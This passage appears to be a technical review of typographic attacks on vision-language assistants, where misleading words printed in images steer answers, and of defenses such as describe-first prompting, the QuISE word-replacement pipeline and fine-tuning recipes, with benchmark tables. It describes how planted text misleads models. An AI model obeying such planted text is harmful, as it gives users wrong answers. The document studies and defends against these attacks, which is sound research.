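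Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost even more on these tests than on street scenes. Its score dropped from 94.4% to 56.7% on scanned documents and from 83.0% to 56.7% on charts. The prompt never tells the model to ignore text, but describing an invoice's colours and composition doesn't help answer a question about the total, and apparently makes a correct answer less likely.

Waseda and colleagues also ran the prompt on Cheng and colleagues' own test, where the larger LLaVA-1.5 rose from 48.5% to 73.3% on attacked images and the smaller one fell from 62.2% to 58.3%. The original finding therefore seems to hold for some models, but it does not hold for assistants in general. The method also roughly doubles answer time. A developer could use the prompt only for object questions, to avoid the delay and the loss of accuracy on other questions, but would first need a way to sort them, and many real questions involve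 both an object and some writing.

Artifact-aware prompting, which Qraitem and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes nearly the opposite approach by having the model look for suspicious words or logos first and then take that inspection into account when it answers. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested it on four assistants and 8,558 attacked pictures. The prompting corrected between 18.8% and 29.2% of the errors caused by the attacks, but spoiled between 2.3% and 13.0% of the answers that had been right despite the attack. For GPT-4.1-mini, it spoiled slightly more answers than it corrected, and overall accuracy fell from 72.7% to 71.9%.

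### Replacing the suspect words

Lu and colleagues' own method, QuISE, edits the picture instead. They first tested what kind of edit helps, using 600 attacked pictures and two assistants. Average accuracy was 57.1% under attack and 88.9% on the clean originals. Changing how the words looked, for example by tilting them, lowering their contrast or using another font, raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while changing or removing their meaning raised it to 86.6%. The models were responding to the meaning of the words, which mild changes in appearance left intact.

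A replacement word can mislead too. Lu and colleagues tested how much harm words did depending on whether they were relevant to the question and whether they fitted the picture. Irrelevant words did little harm, even when they didn't fit the picture. To be safe, QuISE uses words that are irrelevant to the question and don't fit the picture.

For each question, it goes through the following steps:

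1. The assistant answers from the picture as it is.
2. It lists the words it can see, and a separate text detector finds where they are.
3. It picks out the words that might affect its answer to this question.
4. Editing software removes those words, and the assistant approves two irrelevant replacements for each.
5. The software makes two edited pictures, one with each set of replacements, and the assistant answers from both.

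If the two new answers agree, QuISE gives that answer. If they differ, or either is unusable, it keeps the original one.

The last rule preserves the assistant's ability to read text in pictures. Suppose someone photographs a bottle and asks what kind of beer it holds. The word "ale" on the label affects the answer, so QuISE makes two edited pictures, perhaps replacing "ale" with a different unrelated abstract word in each. If the assistant was relying on the label, it will probably give two different answers or none, and QuISE then returns to "ale". If instead someone has stuck the word "vase" on the bottle and asks what the object is, both edited pictures should produce "bottle".

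On the same 8,558 attacked pictures, QuISE corrected 67.9–75.0% of the errors caused by the attacks, depending on the assistant, and made wrong only 0.5–1.1% of the answers that had been right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall score rose from 46.8% to 78.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 72.7% to 85.8%. Much of the gain came from one collection, with misleading text written by a model, that made up more than half the pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 17.1% on that collection without QuISE and 63.7% with it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was already close to 90% on Westerhoff and colleagues' sticky notes, so QuISE had less to correct there.

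The harm figure counts answers that were correct on attacked pictures and became wrong, so it doesn't measure what happens when someone asks about a genuine sign. Lu and colleagues also report that QuISE spoiled none of 9,006 answers about clean photographs of aircraft, food and everyday objects. This suggests that QuISE doesn't harm recognition, but those questions don't require reading either, and QuISE leaves a picture alone if it finds no relevant text in it.

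The reading test averaged scores on 500 questions each from TextVQA and ST-VQA, a similar collection. With QuISE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 80.5% of its undefended average, so an average of 80 would fall to about 64. This substantial loss is hard to see from a harm rate of about 1%.

The agreement rule does prevent a much larger loss of reading ability. With a single edited picture and no check for agreement, the same model kept only 40.5% of its reading score. Requiring three edits to agree raised that to 83.2%, while the share of attack errors corrected fell from 73.9% to 72.4%. More checks like this would probably bring diminishing returns, because the problem starts earlier, at step 3, where QuISE looks for words that could change the answer. On a text question, those include the words the user wants read. After the edit, the assistant may make the same guess from the rest of the scene both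 times, and QuISE then accepts a wrong answer because it is consistent.

QuISE preserves reading ability no better than the describe-first prompt, with which Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept about 84% of its score on RIO-Bench's clean text questions (71.4, down from 84.6). The two tests use different questions, so the difference between QuISE's 80% and the prompt's 84% means little. For a similar loss in reading, QuISE defends much better against attacks. It corrected nearly three quarters of this model's attack errors, whereas the prompt closed only about a third of the gap between its scores on attacked and clean object questions. These two results also come from different pictures.

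QuISE also takes far more computation to run. By the steps above, a picture with one suspect word needs at least six calls to the assistant instead of one: the original answer, the list of words, the choice of suspects, the approval of replacements and the two new answers. A picture with several suspect words may need more, since the assistant must approve replacements for each. Text detection, removal and redrawing take three further models. When the assistant finds no text, two calls are enough, so the average computation depends heavily on how much writing users' pictures contain.

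However, QuISE doesn't need the assistant's weights, and a developer who can reach a model only through its API has few other options. A developer with the weights can fine-tune the model once and then answer each question with a single call. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B would therefore be worthwhile even if it only matched QuISE, which corrects about three quarters of attack errors and keeps about four fifths of the model's reading score.

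## How much does training on misleading printed words reduce errors?

Training removed nearly all of the errors it targeted. When pictures contained misleading words, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 34.1% of Waseda and colleagues' multiple-choice object questions wrong before training and 1.0% or 1.5% wrong afterwards, depending on the recipe. Lu and colleagues instead replaced suspect words in the picture with irrelevant ones, which corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors such words caused, depending on the assistant, though they used different images. It is less clear what the model learned, or how much of the gain would have come from practising the same questions without misleading words.

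### The two recipes

Waseda and colleagues trained six open models, ranging from the 2-billion-parameter SmolVLM to LLaVA-1.5-13B. Each recipe used one pass over 16,000 examples drawn at random from the training half of RIO-Bench.

| Training examples | Multiple-choice object questions | Open-ended object questions | Text questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore-text (IT-RT) | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Read-or-ignore (RIO-RT) | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

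The attacks in read-or-ignore training are all hard ones. The paper doesn't give the attack level for ignore-text training.

The other settings were the same for both. Training added LoRA corrections of rank 16 to the vision encoder and the language model. The learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, started at 0.0001 and decreased along a cosine curve. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B took two and a half hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Building the dataset took about three hours, mostly because Llama-3 had to write the false answers for the text questions.

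Read-or-ignore training therefore includes only half as many object questions. If it leads to equally high accuracy on object questions, the text questions have not reduced that accuracy.

### Multiple-choice results

The attacked scores below are averages over easy, medium and hard attacks.

| Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | Clean, untrained | Attacked, untrained | Attacked, after IT-RT | Attacked, after RIO-RT | Clean, after RIO-RT |
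|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.5 | 73.7 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 97.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 92.5 | 68.3 | 97.6 | 97.0 | 97.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.9 | 65.9 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.1 | 72.4 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.1 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 95.5 | 59.2 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 97.6 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 92.1 | 51.3 | 94.9 | 93.3 | 96.0 |

Across the six models, training removed between 86% and 97% of the errors on attacked images. For the five larger models, the two recipes scored within 0.6 points of each other, so the choice between them depends almost entirely on reading ability, which ignore-text training harms far more. SmolVLM did somewhat worse with the mixed recipe, and on hard attacks it scored 92.2%, compared with 95.3% after ignore-text training. A small model may have trouble learning both behaviours at once, or it may need more than 8,000 object questions. A run with 16,000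 questions of each kind would help distinguish these explanations.

The scores at each attack level hint at what the models learned. Each question has the same four options at every level and only the printed word changes, so a model that simply ignored the word would score about the same at all three levels as on the clean image. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 71.5%, 68.2% and 58.0% on easy, medium and hard attacks. After ignore-text training, it scored 98.5%, 98.7% and 99.7%, compared with 98.4% on clean images. All six models did best on hard attacks after ignore-text training, and five did after read-or-ignore training.

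This pattern fits the striking-out trick, which helps most when the printed word is the most tempting wrong option. General practice with pictures containing words should help about equally at every level, so it doesn't easily explain the order.

A model could avoid errors by reading the printed word, ruling out that option and choosing among the other three. This would add only about a point to the clean score, but it could account for much more of the total score under attack. Qwen2.5-VL-7B already chose correctly on 96.9% of clean images, so if it ruled out the printed option and otherwise chose as before, it would score at least that well under attack. Multiple-choice accuracy can't distinguish this strategy from ignoring the word. A test with the correct label printed on some images could, because a model that ignores words would score as usual and one that rejects them would do much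 worse.

Other researchers have checked the starting scores. Liu and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B without the fine-tuning on the attacked multiple-choice questions and got 70.1%, close to the 72.4% in the table. They also measured 65.0% for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, 53.1% for InternVL3.5-14B and 48.2% for Gemma 3 12B, so newer or larger models are not reliably safer. No other group appears to have published a repeat of the fine-tuning, on these models or newer ones.

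In the nearest work from 2026, Lee and colleagues tried to stop models from treating a typed passage differently from a picture of the same passage, which is a different problem. They tested prompting, steering the model's internal activity, SFT, and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. SFT on conflicting passages worked best, but only moderately well.

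The strongest models in Waseda and colleagues' experiment are well behind current commercial ones, which are also vulnerable. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) added on-screen text to videos to promote a wrong answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave that answer to 56.7% of the multiple-choice questions in one benchmark, up from 9.5% with unaltered videos. It is not publicly known whether fine-tuning would work as well on a model of that size.

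### Open-ended answers

Open-ended questions better test whether a model can name what it sees, because the model has no list of options to narrow down. The score is the share of answers that CLIP places close to a true label minus the share it places close to the attack word.

| Open-ended score | Attacked, untrained | Attacked, after IT-RT | Attacked, after RIO-RT | Clean, after RIO-RT | Easy attacks, after RIO-RT | Hard attacks, after RIO-RT |
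|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 35.3 | 53.4 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 58.7 | 43.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 42.3 | 51.7 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 56.8 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.0 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 61.5 | 59.3 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.4 | 54.0 | 52.8 | 60.0 | 58.0 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 13.0 | 54.5 | 53.2 | 61.5 | 59.0 | 43.2 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 31.9 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 58.1 | 51.0 | 32.1 |

These gains are also large, although the paper's percentages exaggerate some of them. The paper reports a 589% improvement for Llama-3.2-Vision after ignore-text training, but the average score rose from 13.0 to 54.5, an increase of 319%. The 589% figure matches the mean of the separate percentage gains at the three attack levels. On hard attacks the model started from only 3.2, so even a small increase in score there is a large percentage gain.

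The question is "What objects can be seen in the image?", and a model that lists the real objects along with the printed word can score zero. The untrained model may therefore have recognised the objects in more than 3% of pictures, despite its score of 3.2. Some of the improvement comes from leaving the printed word off a list that was otherwise right.

After training, five of the six models still score only 41 to 44 on hard attacks, although they choose the right option on at least 97% of hard multiple-choice questions. Much of this shortfall probably comes from the metric. Write the score as

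$$\text{score} = T - W,$$

where $T$ is the percentage of answers with a true label among CLIP's five closest class names, and $W$ is the percentage with the attack word among them. On clean images there is no attack word to subtract, so the score is just $T$. Now imagine a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that gives exactly the same answers whether or not a word has been added. Its $T$ stays at 61.5. But hard attack words name close relatives of the right answer, and some will fall among the five closest names even if the model never mentions them. If that happens for 17.3% of answers, the score is 61.5 − 17.3 = 44.2, which is what the real model got.

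The drop from clean images to hard attacks supports this reading. Before training, it ranged from 24.6 points for LLaVA-1.5-13B to 54.4 for Llama-3.2-Vision. After read-or-ignore training, it was between 16.5 and 18.5 points for every model except SmolVLM. Such different models would be unlikely to keep almost the same weakness by chance, although they could share one because they all trained on the same kind of data.

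Easy attack words are seldom close in meaning to the right answer, so they give a cleaner estimate of how much printed words still influence the models. For the same five models, scores drop by 1.8 to 2.5 points from clean images to easy attacks. When an answer switches from the true object to the printed word, its score falls from 1 to −1, so a two-point drop could mean that only about one answer in a hundred switched. SmolVLM's score drops by 7.1 points on easy attacks and 26.0 on hard ones, so printed words probably still mislead it fairly often.

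Waseda and colleagues could settle the question without running any model again by scoring the trained models' answers about clean images against the hard attack words. Clean images don't contain those words, so any drop in score would come from the metric alone.

### Which part of the model has to change?

Waseda and colleagues repeated read-or-ignore training with the LoRA corrections in only one part of the model to find out where the models learn this behaviour.

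| Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B, clean | LLaVA-1.5-7B, attacked | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, clean | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.5 | 73.7 | 96.9 | 65.9 |
| Vision encoder only | 90.8 | 83.8 | 96.9 | 62.3 |
| Language model only | 97.2 | 97.8 | 97.9 | 98.5 |
| Both | 97.4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 98.5 |

Training the language model alone works almost as well as training it together with the vision encoder. When only the vision encoder is trained, LLaVA gets less than half of the gain and loses some accuracy on clean images and some reading ability, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets slightly worse under attack.

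The recipe's design makes this result likely. Whether to use the printed words depends on the question, which goes to the language model but not to the vision encoder.

Waseda and colleagues conclude that selective text use depends mainly on the language model's reasoning, but their experiment is too narrow to establish that. It covers only the mixed recipe, and an encoder trained only to ignore text might do considerably better on object questions, as the repairs to CLIP did. The language model is also much larger than the encoder, so training it alone adjusts many more parameters than training the encoder alone.

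The vision-only result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B also looks odd, because its accuracy on clean object questions and both of its reading scores match the untrained model's to the decimal. That would be surprising if training had changed the encoder much. The run may have made only tiny adjustments, in which case it is a poor test of what a retrained encoder could do.

Attempts to fix the encoder without training have also achieved little for assistants. Liu and colleagues silenced text-focused attention heads in the encoders of seven assistants and tested them on RIO-Bench. No model's average on attacked multiple-choice questions rose by more than 1.7 points, though they described the gains as substantial. Qwen3-VL-8B's average rose by 1.6 points with this method and by 26.3 points with fine-tuning.

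Attention maps give a rough view of what training changes inside the language model. For each patch of a picture, Waseda and colleagues divided LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention when answering the question by its attention when asked for a general description. In the photograph of the monitor, the untrained model's final layer concentrated on the words "Remote Control". After either kind of training, an early layer still attended to the words, but later layers attended more to the monitor. The trained models apparently still process the words but give them less weight in later layers. The published maps cover only a handful of pictures, and high attention to a patch doesn't prove that the patch influenced the answer.

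Chen and Ghadiyaram measured something similar more systematically, for misleading speech in videos. They compared the internal scores of the answer options with and without the speech. In the untrained model, the planted answer had an advantage over the other wrong answers at a late layer on 105 of 113 questions. After training against such speech, it still had an advantage on 99. The speech also helped the planted answer on most of the questions the trained model got right. So misleading content can still affect a model that answers correctly, but too weakly to change its answer.

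### How many examples does it take?

Waseda and colleagues trained one model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, on different amounts of read-or-ignore data. Accuracy on object and text questions rose with more data and levelled off by about 16,000 examples, under 7% of the 241,483 available. They conclude that models can efficiently learn when to use text and when to ignore it.

That seems right for this test. But the model was then scoring 97% on attacked multiple-choice questions, and its open-ended scores were probably close to the highest the metric allows, so further improvement would have been hard to see. The remaining training data also has the same overlay style and stock object questions, so more of it would teach the model little new. The levelling-off doesn't show whether another 16,000 examples with different fonts, clean images or true labels would help.

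### The comparison that is missing

All of these gains are measured against models that weren't fine-tuned. Waseda and colleagues also tested a prompting defence, but they didn't train any model on the same number of object questions about clean images. Without that comparison, the effect of the misleading words can't be separated from the effect of practising the questions.

Let $A$ be accuracy on attacked images, with a subscript for the training that the model received. The measured gain has two parts:

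$$A_{\text{conflict}} - A_{\text{untrained}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{untrained}})}_{\text{practice}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{conflict}} - A_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{misleading words}}$$

Only the left-hand side is known. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the mixed recipe, it is 98.5 − 65.9, or 32.6 points.

After read-or-ignore training, all six models became 1.1 to 4.7 points more accurate on clean images. Every model also did better on attacked images after training than it had on clean images before. Learning to ignore a misleading word can't improve answers about images that don't contain one, so the models must also have learned something else, perhaps which kinds of labels Open Images annotators tend to use.

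My expectation would be a poor substitute for the experiment, but there are reasons to think that practice accounts for the smaller part.

The models were still easy to mislead after the companies behind them had trained them on large numbers of ordinary image questions. The gains were also far larger on attacked images (24 to 42 points) than on clean ones. But the models had little room to improve on clean images, and practice at naming objects might help most when an image contains a misleading word. The control would take only two and a half hours per run for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

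Chen and Ghadiyaram did run this control in their work on misleading speech. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which accepts sound as well as images and text, to name the original sound in each of 998 ten-second clips. One version trained on the clean clips, and the other trained on the same clips with a voice naming a wrong sound. Both used the same LoRA settings and 375 weight updates. The researchers then tested both versions on 1,585 multiple-choice questions about other videos, in which a voice gave a wrong answer.

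| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, videos with misleading speech (%) | Gave the planted answer | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.6 | 24.1 |
| Trained on clean clips | 58.3 | 25.4 |
| Trained on clips with misleading speech | 52.0 | 28.1 |

Training on clean clips accounts for 2.3 points of the 8.6-point fall in planted answers, and the misleading speech accounts for the other 6.3. Two more runs of each kind, with different random seeds, gave similar results. However, training on misleading speech lowered accuracy on unaltered videos by about 0.9 points compared with training on clean clips.

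These proportions may not hold for printed words. RIO-Bench uses the same stock object questions in training and testing, so practice could matter more there. Its attacks also look alike in both, which could increase the other part of the gain. In the speech experiment, the test differed from the training in voice, wording, loudness and type of question, which probably helps explain why the overall gain was so much smaller.

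The speech results also show why attack success rates need to be reported alongside accuracy. The model trained on clean clips gave the planted answer to 924 questions. The model trained on misleading speech did not give the planted answer to 107 of these, but it answered only 59 of the 107 correctly and gave a different wrong answer to the other 48.

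## Does the training damage legitimate reading?

Ignore-text training made all six of Waseda and colleagues' models worse at reading. After read-or-ignore training, in which half the examples are text questions, five of the six read about as well as before or better. The scores below are for questions about the writing in everyday photographs. The attacked scores are averages over the two distances at which the software placed the false word.

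| Text questions, accuracy (%) | Clean, untrained | Clean, after IT-RT | Clean, after RIO-RT | Attacked, untrained | Attacked, after IT-RT | Attacked, after RIO-RT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.5 | 30.3 | 53.3 | 45.1 | 22.6 | 53.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 54.5 | 15.3 | 53.2 | 49.7 | 12.0 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.6 | 80.9 | 84.3 | 78.1 | 72.8 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.0 | 68.5 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 60.9 | 85.1 |
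| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 65.5 | 58.5 | 81.3 | 56.2 | 44.4 | 81.7 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 72.3 | 35.4 | 68.9 | 66.3 | 28.3 | 66.5 |

Ignore-text training lowered scores on clean images by 3.7 to 39.2 points, and a model's starting score did not reliably predict the size of its drop. The two Qwen models started within a point of each other, but the newer one lost four times as much. The larger LLaVA model lost twice as much as the smaller one. A developer who tested the training only on Qwen2.5-VL-7B could easily have concluded that it was almost harmless.

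After read-or-ignore training, the only clear loss on clean images is SmolVLM's 3.4 points, which is more than sampling error would explain on 3,166 questions. LLaVA-1.5-13B's drop of 1.3 points could be noise. These two models also gained almost nothing on attacked text questions, while the other four gained 6 to 26 points. A false word had lowered those four models' scores by 4 to 9 points before training, but no longer lowered them afterwards.

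The clean scores may slightly overstate how well the recipe preserves reading ability. Its training questions about text and the test questions both come from TextVQA, so practice with the same kind of question could hide a small loss. The missing control, trained on clean images, would help check for this too.

Their experiment on different parts of the model does show that including text questions in the training data is not always enough to preserve reading. Training only LLaVA-1.5-7B's vision encoder lowered its clean reading score from 49.5% to 41.7%, although half the examples required reading. Training only the language model raised the score to 50.5%, and training both raised it to 53.3%, so training the encoder as well may help reading slightly.

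Reading ability and resistance to misleading text can also improve together without special training. Westerhoff and colleagues point out that both improve as the language model inside LLaVA or Gemma 3 gets larger. The pattern does not always hold, since LLaVA-1.6-7B and 13B did about equally badly on Westerhoff and colleagues' handwritten notes, and a 2024 study they cite, by Kimura and colleagues, found the opposite relation. Still, it is hard to argue that robustness has to come at the expense of reading.

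### Charts and documents

Waseda and colleagues also tested four of the models on standard reading benchmarks that were not used in the training. The benchmarks were AI2D (science diagrams), ChartQA (charts), DocVQA (documents) and InfoVQA (infographics).

| Accuracy (%) | AI2D | ChartQA | DocVQA | InfoVQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 82.9 | 83.0 | 94.4 | 80.2 | 85.1 |
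| after IT-RT | 76.4 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 75.9 | 77.6 |
| after RIO-RT | 81.2 | 84.6 | 94.0 | 78.9 | 84.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, untrained | 52.5 | 17.9 | 23.8 | 21.7 | 29.0 |
| after IT-RT | 46.3 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 21.8 |
| after RIO-RT | 51.5 | 17.7 | 27.0 | 22.4 | 29.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, untrained | 57.6 | 19.1 | 27.8 | 26.2 | 32.7 |
| after IT-RT | 48.9 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 13.9 | 19.1 |
| after RIO-RT | 55.1 | 17.5 | 24.5 | 23.6 | 30.2 |
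| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, untrained | 46.3 | 29.7 | 81.3 | 57.0 | 53.6 |
| after IT-RT | 70.1 | 52.2 | 75.7 | 59.7 | 64.5 |
| after RIO-RT | 67.8 | 68.8 | 89.6 | 65.4 | 72.9 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the most accurate of the four at reading text, lost less than four points on photographs after ignore-text training, but its error rate nearly doubled on charts, from 17.0% to 32.9%, and rose on documents from 5.6% to 8.9%. Testing a trained model only on photographs of signs and packaging would have missed most of this damage.

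The chart score probably fell because the answer to every question in ignore-text training is an object. The habit of giving short answers doesn't explain the drop, since read-or-ignore training also rewards short answers and the chart score was slightly higher after it than before. Eight thousand questions about the writing in photographs were apparently enough to protect chart reading, although presumably few of those photographs contained a chart.

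Some small losses remain after read-or-ignore training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 1.7 points on diagrams and 1.3 on infographics. LLaVA-1.5-13B lost 1.6 to 3.3 points on every test, and its document score fell by about an eighth, from 27.8% to 24.5%. Its score on TextVQA questions fell proportionally much less, and practice may have hidden part of the damage there.

The evidence that read-or-ignore training preserves document and chart reading depends heavily on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The LLaVA models could hardly read documents before the training, and Waseda and colleagues report no outside tests for Qwen3-VL-8B or SmolVLM. All the outside reading tests use clean images, so they don't show whether the trained models would cope with a false total stamped across an invoice.

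### Why Llama's score went up

Llama-3.2-Vision looks like an exception. Ignore-text training lowered its score on photographs from 65.5% to 58.5%, but its average on the outside tests rose from 53.6% to 64.5%. Waseda and colleagues take this to mean that the damage depends on the kind of material, so a model can lose the ability to read street scenes and still read documents and charts.

A more mundane explanation is that the untrained model could read the charts but phrased its answers in a way the scoring rejected. If the correct answer is "42" and the model writes two sentences of working that end with 42, a program that looks for a short matching answer may mark it wrong. Any training on brief answers, even the names of objects, would fix this.

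If this is right, the gains should be largest on the tests where Llama's starting score was implausibly low, and any real damage should appear on the others. The results roughly fit this pattern. Before training, Llama scored 29.7% on charts and 46.3% on diagrams. The much weaker LLaVA-1.5-7B scored higher than Llama on diagrams. After ignore-text training, Llama's scores on both tests rose by more than 22 points. Its score on documents, the only test on which it had started well, fell by 5.6 points from 81.3%.

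The scores after read-or-ignore training also suggest that Llama's original score on photographs understated what it could read. That score rose by 15.8 points, while no other model gained more than 3.8. The 8,000 training questions are unlikely to have taught Llama so much more about reading than they taught the others.

Comparing the two trained versions gives a fairer estimate of the damage, because both had learned to answer briefly. On charts, Llama's ignore-text version scored 16.6 points lower than its read-or-ignore version. The gap for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is similar, at 17.5 points, so Llama no longer looks unusual. On documents, Llama's gap is 13.9 points, and on photographs it is 22.8, over three times the apparent loss of 7.0. These gaps may be somewhat too high, because they include anything the read-or-ignore version learned from the text questions. On diagrams, however, the ignore-text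 version scored 2.3 points higher.

Answer format therefore explains most of the odd result better than the kind of material does, but this is still an inference from scores. Reading a few hundred of the untrained model's rejected answers would confirm or refute it.

### Does the model stop seeing words, or stop using them?

The text-question version of the monitor photograph shows an iMac screen to which the software has added the word "dell". The question asks for the name printed on the computer. All three models attended to both "iMac" and "dell". Untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "dell". The read-or-ignore version attended more strongly to "iMac" than to "dell" in the middle layers, and answered "iMac". The ignore-text version answered "computer monitor".

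Waseda and colleagues conclude that the ignore-text model still detects the text but has lost the ability to read it. However, its answer, "computer monitor", correctly describes the object, and all 16,000 of its training examples asked for an object. The model may still be able to read "iMac" and have learned to name an object whatever the question is.

The reading scores give this some support. In all six models, adding a false word did proportionally more harm after ignore-text training than before it. After training, it cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by about a quarter (from 30.3% to 22.6%), compared with about a tenth before. A false word would make no difference to a model that the training had made blind to words. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 91.1% on documents also rules out general blindness to text in that model.

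One reason for the extra harm could be that every picture in ignore-text training had an added word and an object for an answer. The added word may have become a signal to name an object. Waseda and colleagues could check this by counting how many of the wrong answers are object names, separately for clean and attacked images.

The attention maps can't distinguish between these explanations because they average over all the heads in a layer. A few heads that specialise in reading could stop working without changing the maps much. Comparing the model's internal activity on photographs with and without their text, as Steinberg and Gal do, would test more directly whether the model still registers the words.

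If the model can still read and has only picked up a bad habit, a small share of text questions in the training data might be enough to prevent that habit. Published results cover only two mixtures, one with no text questions and one where they make up half the data. A run with 5% or 10% would take little compute and leave more room for other examples.

### Reading a word and copying it

The reading tests so far all ask questions about text, most of which a model can answer without copying the text exactly. Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, edited a sign from "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and a door label from "PULL" to "PULLa". Models still answered "MOTEL" and "PULL". Their learned expectations overrode the printed text, which is close to the opposite of a typographic attack.

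TextVQA is poorly suited to detecting damage to legitimate reading. Liu, Shu and colleagues found that questions in TextVQA and similar datasets are mostly about clear, meaningful words, so a good guess usually gives the same answer as careful reading. RIO-Bench also gives full marks to any answer that enough people gave, and people correct misspellings too, so a model that corrects a misspelled word instead of reading it exactly can still get full marks.

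TextHalu-Bench has 1,730 examples chosen for isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. People scored 96.8 on it, GPT-4o 45.3 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B 48.3. These models are old by now, and the test also includes hidden and low-contrast text, so not every error comes from a model reading the text it expected instead of the text shown. But Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 79.1% on TextVQA, so a good TextVQA score is a poor guide to how well a model reads unusual strings.

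To find where the guessing starts, the researchers measured how strongly each layer favoured the wrong token over the right one when the model answered incorrectly. Layers that attended more to the text area favoured the wrong token less. The researchers then blended the layer that attended most to the text into the final layer, with a weight of 0.1. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 48.3 to 53.8 and slightly improved its TextVQA score.

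Retraining a small model called Mini-Monkey with added examples that contained leading questions raised its TextHalu-Bench score by only one point, from 46.5 to 47.5, and lowered its TextVQA score from 74.1% to 73.7%. This training is only distantly related to conflict training because it used leading questions rather than misleading printed words.

The same problem appears on a smaller scale when models read documents. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters on 1,455 typed pages and asked 15 systems to transcribe them. In some words they shuffled the inner letters, so "standard" became "sdanartd". The error rate of traditional text-recognition software, which has no language model to suggest a more likely word, hardly rose. General assistants' error rates on English pages rose by up to 6.9 percentage points, though Gemini 3 Flash's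 barely changed.

Qwen3-VL-4B got about 4% of the shuffled words wrong, and only 31% of those errors restored the normal spelling. It also made 7.3 times as many errors on the untouched words as it had on clean pages. Training for document work doesn't guarantee literal copying. The specialised model olmOCR-2-7B restored the normal spelling in 59% of its errors on shuffled words.

Errors of this kind are hard to spot because the output looks right. In an earlier, shorter paper with the same title, Lee, Mohta and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen3-VL on scientific papers in which some letters had been replaced with similar-looking ones. The 235-billion-parameter model lost less accuracy than the 4-billion-parameter model, but 80% of the larger model's errors on the altered words restored the original word, compared with 64% of the smaller model's.

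Lee, Ak and colleagues also measured attention and final-layer activity in Qwen3-VL-4B while it read single highlighted words. In several early and late layers, attention to a shuffled word was higher than to the same word spelled normally, up to about twice as high. The model still rewrote 4.9% of the shuffled words. Nearly all the rewriting happened when the shuffled word produced final-layer activity close to that of the normal word, and stronger attention to the word didn't prevent it.

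This complicates the finding about text-focused layers, although one study compared layers and the other compared words. For the same reason, a map showing strong attention to "iMac" in the monitor photograph doesn't establish that the model would copy the word correctly if it were spelled "iMaac".

### When the scene suggests a different word

The pull towards a familiar word comes from the language on a typed page, but in a photograph it can also come from the objects around the sign. *When VLMs Trust Context* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests this with SceneFaith, a set of 781 pictures made with an image generator. In each, a misspelled word appears in a setting that suggests the correct one, such as "dolphiin" on a sign beside a dolphin. A red outline marks the word, and the model is prompted to return only the text inside it.

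The answers fell into three groups: literal copies, changes to the conventional spelling, and other errors. All 15 models changed some words to the conventional spelling, even though the print was clear.

| SceneFaith, clear print (%) | Copied literally | Rewrote | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.8 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0 | 12.2 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.1 | 19.5 | 2.4 |
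| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 62.2 | 19.5 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 48.5 | 37.9 | 13.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 32.3 | 58.5 | 9.2 |

GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct rewrote words equally often, but GPT-5.5 copied far more words correctly, so the rewriting rate should be reported with a literal-copy rate. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons before answering rewrote almost twice as often as the version that doesn't. In one case, its reasoning included the printed "uher" and a doubt about it, and it answered "usher", while the other version copied "uher". The largest Qwen3-VL showed no such difference between versions.

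These rates come from pictures designed to cause the error, so they are a poor guide to how often it happens with real signs. A few of the errors may be ordinary misreadings. A lowercase "l" and an "i" are easy to confuse, and models rewrote nearly 60% of the words in which one had replaced the other, as in "ieopard".

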